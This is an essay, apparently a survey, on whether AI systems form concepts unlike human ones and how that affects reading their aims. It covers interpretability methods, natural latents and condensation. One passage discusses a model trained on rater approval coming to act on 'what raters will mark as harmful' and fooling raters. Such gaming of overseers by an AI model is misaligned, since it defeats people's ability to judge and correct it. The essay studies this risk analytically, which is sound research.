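# Whether a machine's concepts can differ from human concepts, and what that does to reading its aims

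## What it means for a machine to have concepts of its own

A concept is a way of sorting things or situations that an agent uses to predict, infer or act. People sort animals into dogs and cats, and loans into safe and risky. Machines that learn from data also develop ways of sorting. Their builders mostly do not write these by hand, so they may not match the categories people have words for. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much a machine's concepts can differ from human ones, and the answer affects how well anyone can tell what a machine is trying to do.

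A toy case illustrates the link between a machine's concepts and its aims. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024), an essay on artificial general intelligence (a machine with roughly the whole range of human abilities), describes a machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in the world. Its model of the world must contain something that serves as its concept of a paperclip. If that concept also covers bent wire that can't hold paper, the machine may fill warehouses with such wire, and "it wants paperclips" will be a poor description of its goal.

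### Concepts, words and contents

Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the main candidates as mental representations, abilities and abstract objects. For machines it is easier to start from what concepts do. Shea's *Concept-metacognition* (2019) treats them as tools for thinking that are more or less dependable for tasks such as categorising and planning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, defines a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across contexts. Neither this definition nor Shea's account requires the machine to have a mind, and the survey adds that a concept need not have any natural human description.

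Nobody has to hand a machine such a unit. Kaj Sotala (2015), writing on the forum LessWrong, explains how one can arise from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial which actions bring a numerical reward. Suppose that some action in situation s1 brings a reward, and that each of the situations s2 to s5 offers an action that leads to s1. For the agent's purposes s2 to s5 are alike, however different they look, and one should expect it to group them. Sotala's illustration is a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games. In *Space Invaders*, some screens that looked different but promised similar scores had similar internal representations, while screens that looked alike but promised different scores lay further apart. English has no word for "screens from which about this many points are still to be had", yet the program sorted its world in roughly that way.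 (Human concepts have other sources too, as Sotala grants, curiosity among them.)

A concept is also distinct from the word for it. *Bank* is one English word for two concepts, and many concepts have no word at all. A concept is also different from the physical or numerical pattern that carries it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, use the philosophers' term *vehicle* for the pattern inside the system and *content* for what the pattern represents. Thoughts and sentences have content in the same sense. Anyone who has an artificial network can inspect the vehicle completely, down to the exact value of every number, but the numbers are not labelled with their content.

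A system that writes in English may still have concepts that differ from those of English speakers. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever discuss a system that produces the sentence "Lucie is high risk". They argue that the sentence's English form does not by itself make the output mean that Lucie is high risk. That takes a further argument about metasemantics, or what gives the system's output its meaning. Suppose the system groups Lucie with loan applicants whose records share a statistical pattern that went with unpaid loans in its training data. Among next year's applicants, the pattern may go with something else, and the system will print the same words. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* sees some merit in the reply that a system which has mastered English has thereby taken on its categories. But a system can agree with English speakers on all the usual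 cases and still sort the unusual ones differently, and an observer is less likely to have checked those.

An agent's *ontology* is the full set of categories and variables it uses to model the world. An agent can have more than one, like a physicist who thinks about particles at work and chairs at home. Ceasing to believe that dogs exist changes an agent's ontology, whereas learning that Fido exists and is a dog only adds a belief. An *ontology mismatch* occurs when two agents' categories do not correspond. It may exist from the start or develop later. For example, the same essay raises the concern that a machine with some useful safety property might stop believing that human beings exist as its model of the world changes. Any rule it had learned about human beings would then no longer apply to anything.

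### How researchers look for concepts in a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the numbers it receives from the layers before. *Activations* are the numbers a layer computes while the network processes an input. In a language model, each layer produces a long list of them for every word or piece of a word, and researchers treat the list as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. A single entry, or *neuron*, often responds strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share dimensions. Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis, because neurons can also respond to several concepts when the network has enough dimensions to represent each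 concept separately.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a human-labelled property from a model's activations. To find out whether a model registers the sentiment of a film review, they collect reviews that people have marked as positive or negative, record the activations for each, and fit a formula of the form ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations, W and b are the numbers to fit, and g turns the result into a prediction. If the formula predicts well on new reviews, the activations contain information about sentiment. The model may not use that information, since a layer can hold information that no later layer uses. One test is to remove the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes, but the absence of a change proves little, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Probes are also limited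 as a way to look for concepts that differ from human ones, because they find only properties that somebody has thought to label.

A *feature* is a direction or pattern in activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes an example from Templeton and colleagues, who in 2024 found a component for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the network fixated on the bridge. Such work is based on the idea that activations are roughly a weighted sum, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, with a direction φ for each concept and a weight α for how strongly that concept is present. This idea fits many cases, but researchers have also found representations that it does not fit.

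Researchers use the word "feature" in several ways. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four: a single neuron, a linear direction, an entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (explained below), and part of a circuit, which is a subnetwork that produces some behaviour. Williams and colleagues complain that people also use the word for the thing represented, such as a bridge. Barez and colleagues tie features to concepts that people can interpret, although their definition of a concept is broader. They say researchers have done little work on concepts that matter to a model's computation but fit no human category.

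A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network, trained without human labels to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features out of many. It expands each list of activations h into a much longer list z, then rebuilds h from z. Training minimises ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where D(z) is the rebuilt list. The squared term penalises errors in the rebuilding, and the term weighted by λ pushes most entries of z to zero. Each entry of z is a candidate feature, which people or another language model name after looking at the texts that activate it. Human vocabulary therefore enters only when the features are named.

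The results also depend on the tool. A small autoencoder may yield one feature for *bank* where a larger one yields separate features for investment banks and river banks. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that anyone who uses the method has already assumed that only a few features are active at a time and that they lie along straight directions. The resulting features are therefore one workable way to divide up the activations, and fall well short of an inventory of the machine's concepts.

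Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three conditions from Jacqueline Harding's work on language models to define when a pattern of activations represents some property Z. The pattern must carry information about Z. The model must use that information, so that its performance suffers when researchers remove it. The pattern must also be able to misrepresent, so that if researchers transplant it into the processing of an input that lacks Z, the model becomes more likely to treat that input as having Z. These tests are sensible for a familiar property, but they all need a researcher who can already tell which inputs have Z, which nobody can do when Z is a category that people lack.

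### Human concepts, machine concepts and the overlap

In 2022 Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, drew human concepts and a machine's concepts as two overlapping sets, H and M. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) builds on this drawing. H − M contains the concepts that people have and the machine lacks, and M − H contains those that the machine has and people lack. One candidate for M − H is whatever concept lay behind move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised people who knew how top players usually play, and AlphaGo won the game. Hewitt and colleagues think AlphaGo may have recognised a pattern on the board that people had not thought of, and that the general concept behind the move is not yet understood.

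Hewitt and colleagues expect even the concepts in the overlap to differ on close inspection. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single activation that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would write its concept as *sentiment* with a subscript M, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet mapped. The label is a sensible precaution, but the general claim is a premise of their paper, and taken strictly it would leave the overlap empty. By the same standard two people would share few concepts, since no two people apply even *chair* to exactly the same things. It seems more useful to ask how large a difference is and whether it shows up in cases that matter.

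Ayonrinde and Jaburi divide the region M − H further. *Unfamiliar* concepts are foreign to people at first, but people could come to understand them with effort, a translation or a good explanation. *Alien* concepts matter to the machine's behaviour, and people could not translate or learn them. Hewitt and colleagues use the term differently, calling certain chess concepts alien although grandmasters learned them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definitions would make those concepts unfamiliar. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that understanding networks from the inside depends on there being few or no important alien concepts, a conjecture they call explanatory optimism and develop but do not try to prove. It is hard to show whether a given concept is unfamiliar or alien. Even if nobody has understood move 37 so far, its concept may not be alien. To show that it is, one would need a reason why nobody could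 understand it, however much time and help they had.

### Ways in which concepts can differ

Two agents sometimes share a category but draw its boundary in different places. Kaj Sotala's example is land ownership. Before aeroplanes, hardly anyone needed to know whether owning a field meant controlling the air far above it. Once there were aeroplanes, people settled on a notion of ownership that lets aircraft pass overhead without the landowner's permission. Someone with the older notion and someone with the newer one would use the same word and agree about fences, crops and trespassers on foot, so the difference is easy to miss until an unusual case comes up.

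Concepts can also differ in how finely they divide things. Young children do not separate height from volume, and may think a taller glass holds more juice. Later they split this notion into two. A machine's categories might likewise be finer or coarser than people's. Cappelen and Dever think some communication is still possible in either case. If the machine's content is richer, people can hold on to the part that overlaps with their own, and if it is coarser, they can match it to a whole class of their finer contents.

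Humans and machines may also each have categories that the other lacks. Hewitt and colleagues mention the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a sense of warmth and cosiness, sometimes of friendship, in company. English has no word for it, but a description and some experience of Dutch social life would help an English speaker understand it. Cappelen and Dever describe a similar case involving a machine. Lifespans in a community are falling and nobody knows why, so people feed a data-mining system medical records, weather patterns, crime reports and traffic data. It identifies a crucial factor and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system as instances of it. The factor may be a disease that has no name yet, or a cause that fits neither *disease* nor *violence* nor any other category people have. Either way, the system is sorting things by whether they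 have the factor, and people might learn the category from examples.

In the most radical case, a machine would use a different form of representation. Cappelen and Dever imagine a machine that makes maps and is free to redesign its own methods. An ordinary map already differs from a sentence because it has no subject, predicate or "not". The machine adopts projections that are less and less natural to people, uses a non-Euclidean geometry, merges spatial, temporal and political relations, and uses symbols that have meaning only in combination. At some point nobody could read the result or even recognise it as a map. Nobody has observed such a machine, but the thought experiment poses a problem for defining a concept as a way of sorting, because the map may contain no sorting that anyone could pick out and learn.

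### Difference, intention and legibility

If a machine sorts the world differently from people, researchers can largely determine how differently by experiment, comparing the groupings that models and people make. The results would not settle whether the machine has intentions, or whether anyone can find out what they are.

Whether a machine whose concepts differ from ours can have intentions depends partly on what an intention is. Williams and colleagues point to the philosophical distinction between a proposition and an agent's attitude towards it. Believing that the house is on fire, for example, is different from intending to set it on fire. A researcher who finds that a network represents some state of affairs therefore does not yet know whether the network aims to bring it about. A machine could also steer reliably towards an outcome that no English sentence describes exactly. Philosophers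 could agree on everything such a machine does and still disagree about whether to call that an intention.

People might be unable to read a machine's aims even if all its concepts were human, because they could not locate those concepts in its activations or because its statements about its own goals were false. They might still be able to read the aims of a machine with unfamiliar concepts if they learned those concepts and had some way to test their understanding.

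## The view that capable machines will arrive at our concepts

Some researchers expect that a machine good enough at predicting the world will sort it much as people do. One of their reasons is how children learn words. A child can learn "dog" from a handful of examples, even though those examples fit an enormous number of ways to sort the things in sight. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, infer that the child must do nearly all the work of finding candidate meanings before hearing the word. If the world makes some groupings stand out to any learner, a machine might find the same ones, and people could then describe its aims in ordinary words.

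### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment theorist, has developed this expectation as the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. An abstraction here is a summary of a system that drops most of the detail and keeps what helps predict things elsewhere. The hypothesis combines three claims, and the earlier ones could be true even if the later ones are false.

This view starts from the claim that the world can be summarised compactly. A metal gear contains a vast number of jittering atoms, but their individual movements have almost no predictable effect a few centimetres away, because noise drowns it out. The rest of the machine depends on the gear's angle and how fast it turns. The general claim is hard to dispute, since engineers and cooks could not do their work if such summaries did not exist.

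The hypothesis is also that many kinds of mind find the same summaries. A mouse running from a cat has to track the cat's position and direction, but not the position of each hair. A robot built to avoid cats would face the same physics, so on this view it would come to track much the same variables.

Finally, the view holds that everyday human concepts are among these summaries. Wentworth's rough test is whether people can usually work out what someone means from a few examples, without a definition, as they easily can with "tree".

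This view doesn't require every agent to have the same concepts at the same time. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will acquire one soon after their first snowfall. The environment determines which concepts are good, and experience determines which of them an agent has acquired. A machine could therefore have many concepts that people lack, but they would be unfamiliar rather than alien, in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms. Wentworth allows one exception, for summaries too large to fit in a human brain.

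Differences between cultures count against a strong reading of the hypothesis. Polynesian navigators crossed the Pacific using concepts that modern sailors find hard to follow, even though both groups are human and sailed the same ocean. A weaker reading is compatible with these differences: there may be a limited number of good ways to summarize the world, and which ones a community uses may depend on its tools and purposes. That would still help anyone trying to understand a machine, because they would have fewer candidate concepts to search. The differences also explain why Wentworth is more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions than that human values themselves are.

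### From prediction to shared variables

*The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) makes a more general argument for convergence, based on limited resources. A system that persists has to predict its surroundings, and with limited memory and energy it has to do so from a compressed record. When conditions shift, a record built on accidental regularities takes more memory and energy to maintain than one built on what stays constant. Brains and artificial networks both face this pressure, so both should come to represent the same constant features.

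What stays constant across a system's surroundings tends to be the actual causal mechanisms only if those surroundings vary in many ways that amount to interventions, and if causes work roughly as separate modules. Otherwise the system still finds stable representations, but they need not be causal. A loan model trained on data from one country in one decade has been exposed to few such variations, so there is little reason to expect its categories to match a banker's.

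*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes a theorem by Richens, Everitt and Abel about agents that can handle a large enough family of multi-step goals. Any such agent must contain an accurate predictive model of its environment, in the sense that an algorithm can recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. For goals that chain n sub-goals together, the error in each recovered probability shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, even if the agent usually fails.

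Capable agents must predict well, so they must resemble one another in that respect. But two models can make the same predictions using quite different internal variables. The survey discusses whether those variables must then be translatable into one another, and presents natural latents as a first answer.

### Natural latents

A latent variable is a quantity that an agent infers rather than observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment and agree on the probability of every observation of two parts of it, X₁ and X₂. Alice explains what she sees with a latent variable Λᴬ and Bob with Λᴮ, and these may be quite different. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the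 value of hers.

The answer uses two conditions. A latent Λ satisfies *mediation* if the parts are independent once its value is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

For example, early rolls of a die with unknown bias help predict later ones, but only because they are evidence about the bias. Someone who already knew the bias would learn nothing more from them.

A latent Λ′ satisfies *redundancy* if each part alone determines it, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph roughly satisfies this, since one can read it from any of many small patches of the frame.

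A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same reading, and once the temperature is known, the detailed motions in one chunk give almost no information about those in a distant one.

Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, so each condition has an error, measured in bits. The mediation error is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information that the parts still share when Λ is known. The redundancy error is H(Λ′ | Xᵢ), the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains when only part i is known. Both errors are zero when the conditions hold exactly.

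The central theorem is that any latent Λ satisfying mediation determines any latent Λ′ satisfying redundancy. In the exact case, mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once the value of Λ is fixed, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. By redundancy, both equal Λ′. Λ′ is therefore independent of itself given Λ, which is possible only if it has a single value for each value of Λ.

Wentworth and Lorell prove the approximate version with diagrams. *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms*, a commentary on their paper, replaces the diagrams with a short piece of algebra, which one can set out in two steps:

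H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁)

I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

The first line splits the uncertainty about Λ′ into what X₁ would remove and what would remain after seeing X₁. For the second, note that X₁ can't carry more information about Λ′ than about Λ′ and X₂ together. That larger quantity is the information X₁ shares with X₂, plus whatever X₁ adds about Λ′ once X₂ is known, and the addition can't exceed H(Λ′ | X₂). Putting the lines together gives

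H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

The uncertainty about Λ′ is thus at most the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors, and small errors give a nearly complete translation.

If Alice's latent is natural, it satisfies redundancy, so every latent that satisfies mediation determines it. Bob's latent satisfies mediation by assumption, so it is guaranteed to determine Alice's. If Bob's latent is also natural, each is a function of the other, and the two agents have the same concept under different names.

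Wentworth and Lorell also prove that the redundancy condition is necessary for a latent to be a function of whatever latent Bob might choose. Bob could choose the raw data X₁, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. He could equally choose X₂. Such a latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

### A thousand flips of a coin

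Suppose the two parts are the first and last 500 of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias is near 50 per cent. Given the bias, the halves are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds approximately, because either half gives nearly as precise an estimate of the bias as all the flips do. The standard error of the estimate is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the bias and n the number of flips. That is about 0.016 for 1,000 flips and about 0.022 for 500. The bias is therefore natural in this approximate sense.

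Another property of the same flips is whether the total number of heads is odd or even. Someone who sees all 1,000 flips knows the answer, but if a single flip is hidden, odd and even are equally likely, whatever the other 999 showed. The redundancy error is a full bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no property, so this property isn't natural. An agent that tracked only the bias couldn't tell whether the total was odd or even.

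A machine rewarded for even totals would still benefit from tracking whether a total is odd or even. People understand odd and even, so a concept that fails the conditions can be familiar to humans, though there is no guarantee that capable machines will arrive at it.

A finite run of flips can only approximate a coin's bias, so an agent that wants a definite value has to round. Coarse rounding usually gives the same value for both halves of the run, but the halves still share information that the rounded value leaves out. Finer rounding leaves out less, but the halves disagree more often. Longer runs let the agent keep more decimal places but don't remove this trade-off. Doubling the number of flips shrinks the standard error by a factor of √2, which adds half a bit of information about the bias, whether the run grows from 500 flips to 1,000 or from 5,000 to 10,000.

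Cruder summaries can do better on redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell consider someone who flips a coin in two batches of 1,000, starting with no idea of its bias (every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely). The summary is whether heads or tails came up more often. Unless the coin is very close to fair, both batches have the same majority. The error in inferring the first batch's majority from the second batch is 0.058 bits. By the inequality above, someone who knew the bias would have at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

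They had hoped to extend the guarantee to *stochastic* latents by showing that wherever a good stochastic natural latent exists, a good deterministic one exists too. No single part has to determine a stochastic latent, as long as the other part adds little information about it once one part is known. The exact bias of a coin fits this description better. The online version of *Natural Latents* announced a proof, then withdrew it after Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw.

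In August 2026 Lorell used language models to help prove the result in a form that the proof checker Lean verifies. *Redux: Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* reports that the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. Readers soon cut the constant to 96, and numerical tests suggest that its true value is around 2. The proven bound is still too loose to be of much practical use. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, the bound guarantees only that some deterministic latent has a total error below 0.96 bits, and the answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most 1 bit. For the coin's bias, the stochastic errors total about 1 bit, so the bound guarantees nothing useful.

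### What the guarantee depends on

The theorem is sound, so the doubts concern whether people and machines satisfy its assumptions, and whether its conclusion is the one people need.

The theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the two parts. They can disagree about everything else, so this assumption is easier to meet than it sounds. A person and a machine might well make the same predictions about where a thrown ball will land. But a machine is most useful where it predicts better than people do, as with protein folding or next week's prices, and the assumption fails in those cases. The theorem therefore applies only to the concepts with which a machine matches human predictions.

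The agents must also divide the system into parts in the same way. For example, two particles on a line might always be on the same side of some point. If they are described by their positions, the side is a redundant property, because either position reveals it. Physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles instead. The centre of mass then reveals the side but the distance gives no information about it, so the side is no longer redundant, even though the particles haven't changed.

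Wentworth replies that the universe has a strongly preferred division. Causes act locally, so sensible agents will divide the world into patches of space and time, and how an agent describes the inside of a patch makes no difference. This is plausible for dogs and gears, but less clear for debts or reputations, which have no particular location. A centre of mass is also a sensible variable, yet it is defined without regard to the boundaries between patches. Language models add a further difficulty because they observe text, so some argument would have to connect the division of text into passages with the division of the world into patches.

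It is also unclear how many concepts meet the conditions. Many systems have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be determined from each part alone and the parts are independent given that quantity. Even simple human concepts can be hard to fit to these conditions. For example, no single egg in a bowl of three carries any information about the number of eggs. One could instead treat many different collections of three things as the parts, but it isn't obvious why an agent would group those collections into one system.

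The conclusion is also weaker than the word "translation" suggests, because it concerns what information an agent has and leaves out how the agent encodes it. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. If a machine scrambled a concept with such a function, what it stored would still fully determine the concept, but nobody could recover it. Bob can also use raw data as his latent, which raises the same problem. A hard disk full of photographs determines which of them show dogs, but it has no concept of a dog. Wentworth accepted the criticism about encoding in 2023 and said it had become the main thing to work on.

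His earlier theorems had another weakness, since they described what survives in the limit of infinite distance. How fast a gear turns matters across a room but not in another galaxy, so taking the limit discards the concepts people want to explain. *Natural Latents: The Math* presents the newer framework as a remedy because it handles approximation and so applies at ordinary distances.

Theorems about natural latents show only what would follow if an agent's concept had a certain form, so they cannot establish the whole hypothesis. Experiments would have to show whether trained machines tend to form such concepts, and whether "paperclip" or "consent" is one of them. Wentworth and Lorell do give an informal reason to expect convergence. A natural latent is the smallest variable that makes the parts independent, so a system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel would save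 capacity by using it. They also cite evidence that different networks come to represent things in similar ways, which others have generalised as the Platonic representation hypothesis.

### Condensation

The theory of natural latents treats a shared concept as a single variable, but people's concepts come in layers, with *animal* above *dog* and *dog* above *poodle*. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, addresses these layers directly. It starts from the idea that good concepts make a body of information easy to consult.

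Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains the idea with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and a clerk looks up the answers in notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps answer, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to minimize the expected amount of text fetched.

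Putting everything in one compressed volume would minimise the total text but force the clerk to fetch all of it every time. A separate notebook for each question would repeat shared material, so a visitor who asked about both fluid mechanics and population dynamics would get differential equations twice. The best arrangement puts differential equations in their own notebook, tagged for both subjects. To score well, the clerk's employer has to separate out what different questions have in common, which is close to what people do when they form a general concept.

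In the mathematical version, the questions are given variables and the notebooks are latent variables. The score for a set of questions is the sum of the entropies of all the latents that contribute to them, each conditional on the more general latents above it. The score can't be lower than the joint entropy of the answers. If it equals that minimum for every set of questions, the condensation is *perfect*.

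An example in *A Summary of Condensation and its Relation to Natural Latents* uses 36 points on a plane, arranged in four clusters that form two groups. One model generates the points in order, each from all the points before it. It scores perfectly on questions about an initial run of points but badly on a question about a late point alone, because that point depends on all the earlier ones. A model with variables for the centre of each group, the centre of each cluster and their common shape does much better overall. A person describing the picture would probably mention the same variables.

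Eisenstat's main result applies when two agents have each found a perfect condensation of the same given variables. Any latent in one agent's scheme, together with all the more general latents above it, is then a function of the corresponding set of latents in the other agent's scheme, and vice versa. *Elementary Condensation* concludes that there is a right answer to what the concepts in the data are. The agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case, with one shared latent on top and only noise below.

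A scheme is perfect only if every latent can be recovered from any single given variable to which it contributes, which is a demanding condition. A cluster's centre comes close to meeting it, because one can estimate the centre roughly from a single point. The bias of a coin, Demski's example of a latent at the top of a scheme, is far from meeting it if the given variables are single flips, because one flip gives little information about the bias. One would have to group the flips into batches, as in the example of the two halves. Eisenstat has a version of the theorem with error terms for imperfect schemes. In *Research Directions in Condensation* he argues that even an "almost perfect" condensation is too strict a standard for many cases in which the concepts may still be nearly unique.

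Both agents must also start from the same list of questions, although in the ideal case it doesn't matter how often visitors ask each one, which is a strength of the theory. A machine that needed answers to different questions could organise its notebooks perfectly and still end up with different concepts. Condensation's case for convergence therefore depends on shared interests as well as a shared world, and people and machines may or may not share interests.

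### Inheriting concepts from human text

Language models have a more direct route to human concepts. They learn by predicting enormous amounts of human writing, and people choose their words according to their concepts. A novelist who calls a remark tactless rather than cruel is using a distinction that readers share, and a model that lacked anything like it would predict the next sentences less well. This argument holds even if human concepts aren't natural in Wentworth's sense. If English speakers often wrote about an arbitrary category, learning it would still improve a model's predictions.

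An early test gave this view some support. *Asking without Telling* (2020) examined BERT and ELMo, two language models of the time. It trained a classifier to answer a yes-or-no question by first sorting its inputs into subclasses, without giving it any labels for them. One of the resulting groups was names of people, a familiar human category. Others, such as a division between large and small numbers, went beyond linguists' standard lists. People can easily understand these additions, which fits the view that machines arrive at human concepts, but researchers are also more likely to notice and report groups they recognise.

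A model's written answers are weaker evidence for this view. *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models* (2024) collected the general categories implied by ChatGPT's answers, such as living organisms, inanimate objects and abilities, and arranged them as an ontology. It also notes that, strictly speaking, the model uses no ontology. The model's training documents may well include formal lists of categories, but training treats these lists like any other text.

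The more serious objection is that predicting how people use a concept is different from using it. An anthropologist who has lived for years among villagers who believe in witches may be able to predict whom they will accuse next. In one sense the anthropologist has learned their concept of a witch, but doesn't use it to decide whom to trust. Likewise, a language model could represent *cruel* accurately as part of its model of what people write, while its choices depended on something else.

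Developers commonly train a model further by rewarding answers that human raters approve of. Such a model might come to act on a concept like "what raters will mark as harmful", which matches *harmful* except where raters are easy to fool. The model would still have the human concept and could explain it when asked, so people might wrongly conclude that the model acted on it.

A defender of convergence can answer that if a network already represents *harmful*, training is likely to reuse that concept before building a substitute. This is reasonable, but it applies equally to the substitute, because a model that predicts human writing also has to represent what people say about harm and when they get it wrong. If both concepts are available, training favors the one that earns more reward. Where raters make systematic mistakes, that will be the concept of what raters approve of.

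The argument from human text best supports conclusions about which concepts a language model has available. It gives less support to conclusions about which of those concepts guide the model's behaviour, and none to conclusions about a system such as the program in Sotala's example, which learned to play Atari games from rewards, without any human text. For such a system, the case for convergence has to rest on the structure of the world and of the task.

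## The view that a machine's concepts will differ where it matters

If concepts are tools, an agent with different work to do should end up with different ones. On this view, an agent's purposes, senses and history shape its concepts at least as much as the world does. People and machines share a world, so proponents have to show that the two differ enough in purposes, senses and history to have different concepts. Proponents also have to show why the difference in concepts matters, since a machine that disagreed with people about one case in a thousand would seem close enough for most uses.

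### Reasons to expect different concepts

The Atari example comes from Sotala's *What are concepts for, and how to deal with alien concepts* (2015), which also explains how human values might grow out of rewards. When parents praise a child for sharing toys, the praise eventually makes sharing itself rewarding to the child. If that is right, human ideas of generosity depend partly on human childhoods. A system that learned by winning games or closing sales had no such childhood, so its categories would presumably follow whatever its training rewarded.

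Builders could try to make a machine's concepts more like human ones. In *Concept learning for safe autonomous AI* (2015), Sotala reviews evidence that the human brain forms concepts by a fairly small set of rules, and suggests that an AI system might use similar ones. If so, whether a machine's concepts differ from ours depends partly on how people choose to build it. But someone would have to identify those rules and copy them, and ordinary training on text or rewards doesn't include that step.

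Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity, gave the most extreme version of the view in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect disaster. He described an AI's thoughts as "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and predicted that whatever went on inside GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would translate poorly into human thinking. He also argued against the idea that models inherit human concepts from text. In his view, words record only the surface of human thought and no dataset contains the processes underneath, so a network that learns from text has to find its own way to produce the same words.

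An early draft essay, *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, argues similarly. Human behaviour fits many models of human concepts, and people can't say which is correct because they don't fully understand their own concepts. The essay concludes that subtly different machine concepts are unavoidable. That is too strong, because if the world makes one of those models much simpler than the others, different learners may still settle on it.

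By 2024 Yudkowsky was making a more limited claim, which is easier to defend. In a comment on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he wrote that it wouldn't surprise him to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects larger differences in concepts to do with action, and the largest in *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the inner workings of whoever uses them. "Easy to understand" is reflective in a way that "apple" is not, because whether it applies depends on who is trying to understand. A machine with nothing like effort may have no such category, and might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them.

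Many human values seem reflective in this sense. Wentworth points out in the same discussion that people care whether they are happy or in pain, and want some control over their own futures. A robot that only tried to minimise blue in the universe would need no such concepts to define its goal. Yudkowsky also counts *corrigibility*, an AI's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down, as reflective. If he is right, machines could share our concepts of physics and still lack the concepts that would make them safe.

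But a machine can learn a concept without applying it to itself. Human feelings are facts about the world, and a machine that deals with people has reason to model them. Lucius Bushnaq replied to Yudkowsky that people use their values to understand themselves, so a machine that predicts people well should represent those values fairly explicitly. By modeling people, it could also learn what they find easy to understand. Bushnaq sees little reason, though, to expect the machine to share the values it represents.

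Hewitt and colleagues argue against the idea that larger models will automatically converge on human concepts. People who expect convergence point out that models have gone from barely coherent paragraphs to good poetry and code, and they expect the remaining gap to close too. Hewitt and colleagues give two reasons for doubt. First, small changes to an input, such as a single meaningless word in a prompt, can drastically change a model's response in ways people can't explain. Second, the gap may narrow as machines approach human performance and widen again once they pass it.

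The evidence from altered inputs shows that models draw some boundaries where people wouldn't, though later training could remove many of these differences. The prediction about superhuman machines is less well supported. A program can outdo people by searching further with familiar concepts, much as a calculator does with ordinary arithmetic, so researchers would have to look inside such a machine to know whether it had new concepts.

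Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, expects a superintelligent AI to have options that people could never have imagined and that human concepts fit badly. Since nobody can give a direct example, he asks how ants might have aligned humans with their interests. Ants could perhaps have conveyed that people should leave nests alone, but it is hard to see how they could have conveyed anything about motorways or pesticides. Even a human who agreed with the ants about every situation the ants had ever met would have had to decide alone how to extend the ants' concepts to new situations.

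A useful machine's concepts can only be so foreign. David Jilk, another reader of Wentworth's essay, argues that a machine with a completely different ontology couldn't understand human books or equations. It would have to rebuild science by experiment, which could take decades, and it would be slow to learn how to manipulate people or even to recognise them as a threat. A machine that could use human science would already share many concepts with us, and Jilk thinks it could then probably learn our values too. This is a good objection to what Yudkowsky wrote in 2022, but a weaker one to his 2024 position, which allows for shared concepts of electrons.

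### From different concepts to different motives

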